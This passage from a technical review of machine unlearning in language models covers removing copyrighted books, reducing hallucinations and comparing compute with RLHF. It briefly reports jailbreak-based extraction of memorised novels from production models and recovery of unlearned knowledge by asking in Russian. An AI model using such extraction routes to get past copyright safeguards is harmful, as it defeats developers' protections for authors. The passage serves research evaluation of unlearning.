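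The rule might not involve Harry Potter at all. Yao and colleagues chose BookCorpus so that the normal data would have the same format as the forget set, but the BookCorpus sample prompts are all in lower case, with spaces before punctuation marks and contractions split in two ("would n't"), while the e-book has ordinary capitals and punctuation. A model could separate the two sets by capital letters alone. If it did, it would also give blank output for any other novel with standard formatting, and the utility test would miss this because its prompts also come from BookCorpus. Prompting the model with a different novel that has normal capitals, and with Harry Potter passages converted to lower case, would settle the question.

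A blank output infringes nothing, so it is safe for a developer concerned only with verbatim output. But blanking output this broadly may remove far more than the law requires. A reviewer who quotes a sentence and asks for a comment, or a teacher who wants a summary, could also get whitespace. Yao and colleagues tested only continuations of the novel's text, not answers to questions about it.

### Training towards a generic text

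In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), working at Microsoft at the same time, tried to remove the whole Harry Potter series from the chat version of Llama 2. They rejected gradient ascent from the start because penalising "Harry" in "Hello. My name is Harry" would damage the model's ordinary English, and lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would just make "Hermione" the most likely word.

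Their alternative is to train the model to predict, for every token in the books, what a model that had never been trained on them would have predicted. They call this the generic prediction and combine two ways of estimating it.

The first starts by doing the opposite of unlearning. They train a copy of the model further on the books, which gives a *reinforced* model with an even stronger tendency to write about Harry Potter. Tokens whose scores rise in this training are probably specific to the books, so the method lowers them:

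$$v_{\mathrm{generic}} = v_{\mathrm{baseline}} - \alpha\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\mathrm{reinforced}} - v_{\mathrm{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of scores for all the tokens, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\alpha$ is 5. For example, if "Ron" scores 12 in the baseline model and 14 in the reinforced one, while "Sarah" falls from 7 to 6, the generic score is $12 - 5 \times 2 = 2$ for "Ron" and 7 for "Sarah", so the model learns to write "Sarah". The method fails when the baseline model already gives a name such a high probability that reinforcement makes little difference.

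"Who's Harry Potter?" makes a model forget the books partly by replacing their distinctive terms. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with an ordinary substitute: "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The baseline model reads the altered passage, and its predictions become the training targets for the *original* passage. The model thus learns to respond to "Harry Potter studies" as if Harry Potter were an unknown boy. However, it might then introduce a character as Harry and have him say that his name is Jon. To limit this, the training skips each substituted expression after its first appearance in a block of text.

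The final fine-tuning took about 150 steps and one hour of GPU time, compared with 184,000 GPU hours for pretraining Llama 2. Eldan and Russinovich tested how much knowledge of the books remained using 300 prompts based on passages from them. Their familiarity score, which counts explicit details from the books five times as heavily as unprompted mentions of wizards and magic, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, falling from 57.7% to 55.7% over 120 steps. Reinforcement without the substitutes removed little, while the substitutes alone could reach the same familiarity score only with a larger drop in benchmark scores.

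Some knowledge of the books survived unlearning. The model could still produce their insult for wizards with non-magical parents, and its list of fictional schools included a Hogwarts from an invented series called "Harry Hex". Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could attack it, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon contested the result, arguing in its subtitle that removal is "harder than reported". Asking in another language can be enough to recover the knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes asking a model unlearned on Harry Potter, in Russian, who Harry Potter was. The model correctly identified him as a character in J. K. Rowling's novels.

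### A blank or a false answer

When asked who Harry Potter is, Eldan and Russinovich's model replied that he "is a British actor, writer, and director". Yao and colleagues object to this answer and argue that no answer is better than a false one. A user can see that whitespace is a failure but has no way to notice that a plausible answer is false.

The case for substitutes is strongest where no true answer exists. Given "Ron and Hermione went", the model continued "to the park to play some basketball", which gives the user a good continuation of the story and copies nothing. Substitutes also keep the model's English intact on prompts that happen to contain common names. Copyright complaints are about copied prose, so most of the relevant prompts have no true answer, and for them substitute text seems clearly better than a blank.

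For factual questions, Yao and colleagues have the better argument. An unlearned model is usually expected to act like one that never read the books. But a model trained on the rest of the internet would know who Harry Potter is from encyclopaedias and film reviews and would not need to guess, so this standard does not justify the false biography. Eldan and Russinovich accept that their method may remove more than the books, and suggest restoring the other knowledge by fine-tuning on related material.

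Eldan and Russinovich also rely on a second, stronger model, GPT-4, for the substitutes, whereas Yao and colleagues assume the developer has no such model. The Harry Potter books are an easy target for the substitution technique because they are full of invented names, such as "Quidditch", that can be replaced. Eldan and Russinovich doubt that it would transfer directly to non-fiction such as textbooks, whose ideas have no such names.

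### Comparison with a model that never read the books

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) could measure forgetting more strictly because they built the reference model that is usually missing. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one copy on the books and on articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, and another on the wiki articles alone. The second copy shows how a model behaves when it has learned about the books without being trained on their text. An ideal unlearning method would turn the first copy into the second.

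Their benchmark has six criteria. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about its contents, or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should also keep its other abilities, even when the forget set is large or removal requests arrive one after another. The table gives their results for the first two criteria and for utility, which they measured with questions about the wiki articles. All scores measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

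| Method | Verbatim text | Knowledge of the books | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with KL term | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Mixing two models | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

A model that has never seen the text scores 14.3 for reproducing it, because two pieces of English prose share common words. A score of zero is therefore a sign of damage, and the same reasoning applies to the 0% leak rates of Yao and colleagues. Gradient ascent with the KL term is the closest to their method, lacking only the mismatch loss. It came near the reference model on verbatim text, but utility dropped from 66.9 to 37.2. That is a far greater loss than Yao and colleagues report, probably because the wiki questions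 concern the same characters as the books, while BookCorpus is unrelated to them. The model had memorised the books almost completely before unlearning (99.8), so this is also a better test of removing memorised text.

The method in the last row uses the reinforced model of Eldan and Russinovich without their substitutes or fine-tuning. It runs the original and reinforced models side by side and subtracts the tendency towards Harry Potter from each prediction. Lee and colleagues count it as a failure on knowledge because it scores almost as high as the original. For copyright, this result is close to ideal, since the model stops reciting the prose but retains the facts and loses little else. However, both sets of parameters still contain the books.

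In the experiments with books, all eight methods in the study failed the test of hiding that the text was in the training data. Even if a method passed, a user who found that the model failed on only one novel could infer that someone had asked for its removal. In the experiments with news articles, utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and it generally fell again with each of four successive requests. A developer who received requests from thousands of authors would have to handle both a large forget set and repeated removals.

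### Memorised books and the courts

Most models have not memorised most books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that memorisation varies greatly by model and book. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, and could reproduce nearly all of that novel from its opening words alone. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the same novel on commercial models from 2025, which have safeguards against copying. It recovered about 77% of the novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without a jailbreak, and 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. A developer therefore has to measure which books a model has memorised before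 deciding what to unlearn, and the most memorised books are memorised far more thoroughly than anything in the experiment of Yao and colleagues.

Blocking a model's output may be enough to avoid infringement in some countries but not in others. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), a Munich court held that a model that has memorised song lyrics contains a copy of them in its parameters, and that both this copy and the output infringe copyright. On that view, filtering the output or training the model to withhold the lyrics does not end the infringement if someone can still extract them. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's parameters were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the training images. Both were first-instance rulings, open to appeal, and the facts differed, since the model in the Munich case reproduced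 the lyrics almost word for word. In the United States, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025) ruled for Meta after noting that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books. None of the courts prescribed a method of unlearning, but each considered what the model retained or could reproduce. A developer who relies on unlearning would therefore need evidence from determined attempts at extraction as well as from ordinary prompts.

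## Reducing hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Unlearning looks poorly suited to reducing hallucinations because facts are largely independent of one another. Training a model not to give one wrong date of death should have no effect on what it writes about a footballer's nationality. In contrast, harmful answers share phrases and methods, and the chapters of a novel share names and style, so unlearning some of them can affect the rest.

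Yao and colleagues raise this puzzle and reply that the model doesn't have to correct any facts. It only has to learn which questions to leave unanswered, based on how the questions in the forget set differ from those in the normal data. This is much easier and could carry over to unseen questions. Users can trust a model more if it leaves unanswered the questions it would have gotten wrong, but they gain little if it is silent whenever a question has a certain style.

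### The HaluEval experiment

The negative examples came from *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark of false answers. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing models, the question-answering part of HaluEval uses HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia. ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and a filtering step selected among them. Because the answers were written by ChatGPT rather than by OPT or Llama 2, the forget set may include questions that these two models answered correctly.

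Yao and colleagues used 70% of the examples for unlearning, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They again used TruthfulQA as normal data. They ran the same update on the same three models for 1,000 batches, but gave the KL loss half the weight it had for harmful answers and copyrighted text.

To measure hallucination, they used BERTScore to compare each reply with the false answer and the correct one. BERTScore rates how similar two texts are, using a language model's internal representations of their words. A reply counts as hallucinated if it is 10% more similar to the false answer than to the correct one. The last column shows the reward model's score for answers to TruthfulQA questions.

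| Model and training | Hallucination rate, unlearned questions | Hallucination rate, unseen questions | Diversity, unseen questions | Utility reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 58.5% | 60% | 0.836 | -3.604 |
| Trained on fiction | 48% | 46% | 0.569 | -5.697 |
| Gradient ascent | 11% | 9% | 0.012 | -3.917 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 15% | 10.5% | 0.132 | -3.958 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 60% | 55% | 0.838 | -3.630 |
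| Trained on fiction | 48% | 43.5% | 0.587 | -5.700 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.5% | 9% | 0.014 | -3.324 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.059 | -3.473 |
| Llama 2, original | 49.5% | 45.5% | 0.473 | -3.467 |
| Trained on fiction | 48% | 43.5% | 0.475 | -3.144 |
| Gradient ascent | 13% | 8.5% | 0.012 | -2.579 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 11.5% | 8.5% | 0.005 | -2.100 |

Llama 2's hallucination rate on the unlearned questions fell from 49.5% to 13% with gradient ascent, and to 11.5% with mismatch added. On unseen questions it fell from 45.5% to 8.5% with either variant. None of the six unlearned models did worse on unseen questions than on unlearned ones, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise a type of question rather than to avoid particular answers.

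### What the hallucination rate counts

The hallucination rate is a poor count of false statements. After training on fiction, OPT-1.3B responded to questions with scraps of invented prose, as all seven of its printed replies to unseen questions show. The measure still classed 46% of its replies as hallucinated. These replies can hardly have matched ChatGPT's false answers in content. They more likely matched them in form, since HaluEval's correct answers are often just a name or a year, while its false ones are often whole sentences. Yao and colleagues chose BERTScore because it is supposed to be insensitive to this difference in length, but this result suggests that length still affects the score too much.

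The rates after unlearning are also doubtful, but the error makes the method look worse than it was. Yao and colleagues conclude from the remaining rate of about 10% that hallucination is harder to unlearn than harmfulness or copyrighted text. But with mismatch, Llama 2's replies to unseen questions had an average diversity of 0.005. If the 8.5% that counted as hallucinated had been ordinary sentences, with the original model's diversity of 0.473, they alone would have raised the average to about 0.04. Most of them must therefore have been blank or repetitive, and the model probably made almost no statements, true or false, in reply to these questions.

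### Recognising a question or knowing the answer

HaluEval's questions are mostly obscure trivia paired with deliberately false answers, whereas TruthfulQA collects questions that invite popular misconceptions. Yao and colleagues describe the datasets nearly the other way round, calling HaluEval's questions intentionally misleading and TruthfulQA's straightforward, and say that this difference lets the model distinguish them. The KL loss therefore preserves the original model's behaviour on TruthfulQA's questions, where that model is especially likely to repeat a falsehood.

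The two sets differ in style. A typical HaluEval question is "Who lived longer, Nebraska poet James Emanuel or sci-fi author Philip K. Dick?", while one TruthfulQA question is about what happens if you find a penny and pick it up. A model can separate the sets by style alone, without detecting which answers it lacks, and the printed replies suggest that Llama 2 did so. After gradient ascent, it left 13 of 14 HaluEval questions blank, including one about a venue of the Northern Soul movement that the original model had answered correctly with the Twisted Wheel club in Manchester. On TruthfulQA, the unlearned model still answered a question about which films remain banned in Australia, and began its list with *Life of Brian*, which isn't banned there.

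The rule also affected at least one question from the normal data. Both unlearned versions of Llama 2 gave a blank reply when asked where the Pilgrims first landed, a question that would fit well in HaluEval. Yao and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that unlearning might cause refusals on normal prompts.

After unlearning, Llama 2's utility reward was well above the original model's, and a few of its printed answers improved. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, the original model wrote that they burn the books, and the unlearned model wrote that they put out the fire. But the higher reward is weak evidence of better knowledge, because the reward model scores how much people would like an answer. Yao and colleagues did not grade the answers for truth, although TruthfulQA was designed to allow this, and neither gradient ascent nor the KL loss contains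 a source of new facts.

#### A test that would separate the two

One could settle the question by splitting HaluEval's test questions into those the original model answers correctly and those it doesn't, then counting how many in each group the unlearned model still answers. If the unlearned model stops answering when it lacks the correct answer, it would still answer the first group but not the second. If it stops answering because of the questions' style, it would answer neither group, but would start answering again if the same questions were rewritten in the style of TruthfulQA.

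The scoring also has to distinguish silence from knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

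which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the rest. With $t = 0.5$ it scores $30 - 70 = -40$. A model that leaves everything blank scores 0, and one that answers only the 30 questions it knows scores 30. An accurate hallucination rate would be zero for both of the last two. Under this rule, the unlearned Llama 2 would probably beat the original on HaluEval while scoring close to zero.

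### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues also explain where hallucinations come from, which shows why unlearning wrong answers can't be expected to produce right ones. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, and prove that a pretrained model's error rate in writing statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

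When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Unlearning one of those would leave 363 other wrong dates. If the model had assigned all 365 dates equal probability, unlearning one would raise the probability of the right date from 1/365 to 1/364.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined give credit only for correct answers, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". RLHF may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF reward models inherit human annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce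 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Unlearning has the opposite incentive, which is an advantage, because it penalises wrong answers but does not penalise giving no answer. However, the update used by Yao and colleagues does not reward correct answers to HaluEval questions either, so a model can fully satisfy it by answering none of them.

### Training a model to say it doesn't know

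*R-Tuning* (2023) first finds the questions in a training set that the model can't answer correctly. It then trains the model to decline those, for instance with "I don't know", and to answer the others. Because both groups come from the same data, style is much less useful for telling them apart, and the model has to rely on some internal sign of whether it knows the answer. *R-Tuning* reports that the ability to decline carries over to other tasks and improves when the model trains on several tasks at once. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the same procedure to models that look up documents before answering.

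This method trains on positive examples and needs the correct answers, at least to check the model's replies. A benchmark like HaluEval already includes these answers. Yao and colleagues used them to measure hallucination, so they could also have used them to sort the questions.

*Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the erased wrong answer with a neutral reply such as "I don't know". It reports results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, but only the fine-tuned model gives users the information they asked for. As on TOFU, a model can also start giving the fixed reply to questions it could have answered.

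### Captions that mention absent objects

Unlearning has had better results against hallucination in models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, such as the landing gear of an airliner in flight. To reduce these errors, *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies gradient ascent only to the part of the sentence that names the absent object.

They needed a cheap way to find such objects. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, scores how well a phrase matches an image, and they took the best match between each object's name and any region of the picture. In 200 captions that they labelled by hand, at most 1.6% of the objects scoring above 32 were hallucinated, and at most 2.3% of those scoring below 23 were real. With thresholds of this kind, they collected negative and positive sentence parts from the model's own captions, as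 well as whole captions with a high average score. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{pos}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{neg}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{sent}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{neg}}$ is gradient ascent on the negative parts, and the other two terms are ordinary training on the positive parts and the whole captions.

The table gives the percentage of responses in which people found a hallucination, and the score on POPE, a test with questions about whether a certain object is in the picture.

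| Model | Hallucinated responses, before | After | POPE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 69% | 45% | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA | 42% | 24% | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| mPLUG-owl | 60% | 46% | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 31% | 14% | 87.8 | 88.1 |

GPT-4 rated the captions about as informative as before, so the models did not reduce hallucinations just by saying less. On LLaVA, the method left 24% of responses hallucinated, compared with 40% for a released version trained with RLHF and 28% and 29% for versions trained with two forms of DPO. The models became much less likely to mention absent objects but only slightly better at telling whether an object was there, with POPE scores rising by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

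Restricting gradient ascent to part of a sentence helped. On MiniGPT4, unlearning whole captions reduced the rate of hallucinated responses only to 56%. Removing the loss on whole captions gave the lowest rate, 39%, but the text became fragmented and mostly unreadable. Training on whole captions without unlearning reduced the rate to 58%, so positive examples alone achieved nearly half of the full method's improvement.

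Unlearning probably suits image captions better than trivia because the picture contains the right answer. If the model stops inventing landing gear, it can still describe the aeroplane and the clouds. When it stops giving a wrong birthday, it has no similar source for the correct one. CLIP can also check every caption automatically, so Xing and colleagues can use the model's real mistakes as negative examples.

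### False answers that unlearning adds

Unlearning can also create hallucinations, such as the false biography of Harry Potter and the invented parents of a TOFU author after NPO. The squeezing effect makes such answers likely, because nearly all the close alternatives to a factual answer are false.

Some replies from the HaluEval experiment are also worse than the original model's. When asked what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, the original OPT-1.3B mentioned excavation and research. After gradient ascent and mismatch, it wrote that they work on "things that aren't part of archaeology". Gradient ascent alone turned seven of the eight printed answers to TruthfulQA questions into strings of unconnected words and left the eighth blank. The utility reward barely reflected this damage, falling only from -3.604 to -3.917.

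These individual replies don't establish how often unlearning adds a falsehood, but later work treats it as a problem to fix. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) proposes shifting the model's attention so that it unlearns without hallucinating, and *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) aims to reduce hallucination and degenerate text after unlearning.

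## What unlearning costs compared with RLHF

Yao and colleagues timed both methods on OPT-1.3B, using one 80 GB A100 GPU. They ran all three stages of RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, with mostly default settings. Unlearning took about 2% as long as RLHF, and roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The scale of their run-time chart ends at 8 hours, so if RLHF took about that long, unlearning took just under ten minutes.

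The comparison covers one complete run of each method, not the time each needs to reach a given harmful rate. Unlearning ran for 1,000 batches of two negative examples each, which is about when Yao and colleagues had seen the harmful replies stop. RLHF ran for about its default length, which may be longer than this task requires.

### Where the gap comes from

By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process one token: one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on the token takes about $6N$ operations, because computing the gradients adds another $4N$.

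An unlearning step trains the model on a bad answer, a random answer and a normal answer, which takes $18N$ FLOPs per token if the three texts are equally long. Running the original model on the normal answer adds $2N$, for a total of $20N$.

In PPO, the actor generates an answer, and then all four networks process it. If the four are equally large, processing it takes $8N$ of compute. Training the actor and the critic on the answer takes another $12N$, so the total is again $20N$, plus $2N$ for generating the answer.

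A single PPO step therefore takes hardly more compute than an unlearning step. The gap must come from the number of examples, the extra stages and the time it takes to write answers. The table shows how these add up for InstructGPT's data sizes, assuming that training uses each prompt once and the reward model processes two answers per prompt. The totals are per token of text length.

| Training | Texts | Operations per token | Total |
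|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | $6N$ | $78{,}000N$ |
| Reward model | 66,000 | $6N$ | $396{,}000N$ |
| PPO, including writing | 31,000 | $22N$ | $682{,}000N$ |
| RLHF, all stages | | | $1{,}156{,}000N$ |
| Unlearning | 2,000 negative examples | $20N$ | $40{,}000N$ |

Unlearning comes to 3.5% of RLHF in this example. The RLHF run for OPT-1.3B used different data, so it is partly luck that the figure is close to 2%, but the example shows that gradient ascent doesn't have to be especially efficient to produce a gap this large.

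If RLHF also had only 2,000 prompts, its three stages would need $12{,}000N$, $24{,}000N$ and $44{,}000N$ of compute. The total would be $80{,}000N$, only twice as much as unlearning needs, so most of the saving in the example comes from using less data. RLHF might not work well with so little data, because a reward model trained on 2,000 pairs would score answers less accurately. The run-time measurement doesn't test how much data each method needs.

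The number of operations is also a poor guide to time, especially when a model writes. A model can read all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it writes them one by one, and the processor must fetch every parameter from memory for each token. OPT-1.3B occupies 2.6 GB at two bytes per parameter, and this type of A100 can fetch about 2,000 GB per second. Writing therefore takes at least 1.3 milliseconds per token, or about a third of a second for a 256-token answer. Reading the same answer takes about 2 milliseconds at the processor's peak speed.

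Generating many answers in parallel reduces the waste, because one fetch then serves all of them. The time PPO loses depends on how many answers fit in memory at once. Unlearning avoids the problem during training because it uses only existing texts.

### How well the count holds up

The least accurate assumption is that the mismatch loss uses one random answer per bad question. ByteDance's code uses five, so a batch of two negative examples needs $88N$ operations per token instead of $40N$, and the total for the whole run is $88{,}000N$. By this count, unlearning needs slightly more operations than RLHF on the same 2,000 prompts.

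Without the mismatch loss, the run's compute is $28{,}000N$, compared with $24{,}000N$ for the fiction baseline, which trained on 2,000 batches of two texts. These figures are consistent with the finding that unlearning takes about as long as fine-tuning.

Assuming four equally large networks overstates the compute RLHF needs. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size even when the actor had 175 billion parameters. With networks of these sizes, a PPO step takes about $12N$ operations per answer token, including generation, instead of $22N$.

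With LoRA, the frozen parameters need no gradients of their own, so the compute for a training pass is closer to $4N$ than $6N$, and the compute for an unlearning step is about $14N$. This applies to the Llama 2 runs but not to the timed run, which didn't use LoRA.

### Memory

Memory determines whether a developer can run a method on a given machine. In a common set-up, training with AdamW takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A frozen model takes two bytes per parameter.

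Unlearning trains one model and keeps one frozen copy, so it needs 18 bytes of memory per parameter. PPO trains two networks and keeps two frozen ones, so it needs 36 bytes per parameter if all four are the same size. For OPT-1.3B, unlearning needs 23 GB and PPO needs 47 GB, so either fits on the 80 GB processor. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 126 GB for unlearning and 252 GB for PPO, which are both too large for that processor.

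Both figures leave out the intermediate results stored during training, and PPO also needs memory for the answers generated during training. This may explain why Santacroce and colleagues say PPO needs more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, while the count above gives 2.25 times.

With LoRA, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB for its frozen parameters and comparatively little for the trained matrices. Neither unlearning nor PPO then needs a separate copy of the original model, but PPO still needs a critic and a reward model.

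### What the 2% leaves out

If the processor rents for $2 an hour, eight hours of RLHF cost $16 and ten minutes of unlearning cost about 30 cents. The saving in the experiment was less than an hour's wage in many countries, so at this scale labour costs matter far more than computing costs.

#### Collecting the examples

Yao and colleagues say that negative examples are cheaper to collect than positive ones but don't put a price on either. Suppose that people earn $20 an hour and need half a minute to confirm that an answer is harmful, one minute to choose the better of two answers, and five minutes to write a good one. For 2,000 prompts, the costs are then:

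- $333 for confirmed negative examples
- $667 for preference pairs
- $3,333 for written answers

With these invented wages and times, writing answers costs ten times as much as confirming bad ones, while ranking answers costs only twice as much. The comparison therefore depends on the stage of RLHF.

Neither method had data costs in the experiment, because both used existing datasets. A developer can reuse the same normal data for many unlearning runs, but may have to assemble a new set for a model that does specialised work.

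#### Finding settings that work

The settings for unlearning harmful answers varied widely between models and between versions of the method. Over six runs, Yao and colleagues used four different weights for gradient ascent, from 0.05 to 2, and three learning rates, the highest a hundred times the lowest. Trying every combination of these values on one model would take 12 runs, or about 24% of the time RLHF takes. Fifty runs would take about as long as RLHF.

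RLHF also needs tuning, and PPO has more settings to tune than unlearning does. But the comparison used chosen weights for unlearning and mostly default settings for RLHF, so it did not account for the tuning that either method needs.

#### Checking the results

The loss is a poor guide to when harmful replies stop, so a developer has to have the model generate answers and examine them. Yao and colleagues' tests needed at least 1,000 answers from each unlearned model. If OPT-1.3B generates them one at a time, at 256 tokens each, memory speed alone limits it to finishing in no less than five and a half minutes, which is more than half the time that unlearning took. A careful search through many settings therefore requires much of the text generation that unlearning avoids in training.

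#### Running it again

Developers discover new kinds of harm after release, and their policies change. Yao and colleagues name quick compliance with new policies as one use for unlearning. A ten-minute unlearning run has a clear advantage here over repeating an RLHF pipeline that takes all day, since a developer could make 50 such corrections in the time of one RLHF run.

Repeated unlearning may make a model less useful, since successive removal requests generally lowered utility in the MUSE experiments. Like unlearning, RLHF doesn't have to start from scratch for each correction, because a developer can train the existing model further on new preference data.

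### Cheaper ways to train on preferences

The RLHF pipeline in the 2023 comparison used PPO. Developers now have several alternatives that need fewer computing resources, some of them no more than unlearning. The table applies the same rules to each, assuming equally large networks. The figure for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning without a critic, assumes that a simple program computes the rewards.

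| Method | Operations per token | Memory per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, per answer | $6N$ | 16 bytes |
| Unlearning, per negative example | $20N$ | 18 bytes |
| DPO, per pair | $16N$ | 18 bytes |
| PPO, per answer | $22N$ | 36 bytes |
| GRPO, per answer | $12N$ | 18 bytes |

#### DPO

DPO uses $12N$ of compute to train the model on two answers and $4N$ to run the reference model on both. A pair therefore takes less compute than a negative example does in unlearning. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers beforehand adds $6N$, for a total of $22N$, which is about the same as for unlearning.

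In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,407 pairs from a safety dataset. One pass over that many pairs takes about $39{,}000N$ of compute, almost the same as the simple count for unlearning on OPT-1.3B. They report that U2A, their method of selecting and weighting negative examples, is computationally much more efficient than DPO and PPO. However, U2A computes a gradient for every remaining candidate in each selection round. If that takes $6N$ per token, three rounds over a large pool already take more compute than one pass of DPO over the same number of pairs.

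#### GRPO

GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average instead of a critic's estimate. The $12N$ in the table covers generating one answer, reading it once with the current model and once with the reference model, and training on it. With eight answers per prompt, the total is $96N$, so GRPO saves memory more reliably than time.

Some developers now use GRPO for unlearning itself. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed one such method, RULE, on four A800 processors, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. RULE first trains a model to refuse questions about the unwanted material, then uses GRPO to reward it for refusing those questions and properly answering similar harmless ones.

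| Task | Training examples | Time on four processors | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about real people (RWKU) | 12,000 | 21.2 hours | 85 |
| Harry Potter books (MUSE) | 5,988 | 6.8 hours | 27 |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | 80 | 1.8 hours | 7 |

The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these times aren't directly comparable with those for OPT-1.3B. Even so, unlearning from 80 examples took nearly as many processor hours as the chart shows for the entire RLHF pipeline on the smaller model. Unlearning is a goal that different methods can pursue, and a method that uses reinforcement learning loses the compute savings of gradient ascent.

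RULE's extra computation produced more thorough forgetting. On the Harry Potter books, the score for remaining knowledge was 1.4 after RULE and 45.4 after NPO with a KL term. However, RULE also scored lower on the knowledge the model was meant to keep, at 46.3 compared with 67.3 for NPO with the KL term.

Pang and colleagues also found that RULE spends some of its training time generating answers from which the model learns almost nothing. This happens once the model consistently answers a question well, because all the answers in a group then earn similar rewards and comparing them gives little to learn from. Their method, ReRULE, stores the answers from groups with low rewards and trains on them again later, in addition to the usual updates. This lengthened training by only 4% to 11% and raised the score for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter task from 46.3 to 56.2. Since the extra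 updates reuse finished answers, the small increase in training time fits the view that generating answers takes up much of that time, though the increase also depends on how many answers each update reuses.

#### Answers and rankings written by AI

A second language model can write the preferred answers or rank answers in place of people. Writing 50-token refusals to 2,000 harmful prompts takes 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, compared with $3,333 for people at the wages above. Having a model compare 2,000 pairs of longer answers would cost a few dollars more.

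The case for unlearning rested mainly on the price of positive examples, so cheaper examples weaken it more than any saving in computation does. Safe Unlearning already got its refusals from GPT-4o, and a fixed refusal is even cheaper.

AI-written answers can't always replace human-written ones. For example, a good reply to a question about lethal doses depends on who is asking and why, so a developer may need experts to decide what to include. Unlearning has no advantage in such cases either.

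### Which savings remain

Unlearning saves little or no computation compared with DPO on the same number of prompts, and it needs about the same memory. It still uses less computation than methods that write new answers during training. It also suits developers who have bad outputs but can't send the prompts to another model, perhaps because they contain private data, and who would find a fixed refusal no more useful than a blank reply.

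All the running times above come from models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Dividing one method's operation count by another's cancels $N$, so the ratio doesn't depend directly on model size. But larger projects also use more data, longer answers and many processors at once, so the 2% figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

For a company that trains its own large models, the saving may also be small relative to the total computation. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning of their largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second) and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Replacing both stages with a method that used 2% as much computation would have saved less than 2% of the total. The saving matters more to a developer who downloads a pretrained model and runs only the later stages.

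## How the resulting models compare with RLHF models

Yao and colleagues claim that unlearning aligned OPT-1.3B better than RLHF did, while taking 98% less running time. They trained the model on PKU-SafeRLHF with each method, then ran the tests from the harmfulness experiment on both resulting models, using 200 prompts of each kind.

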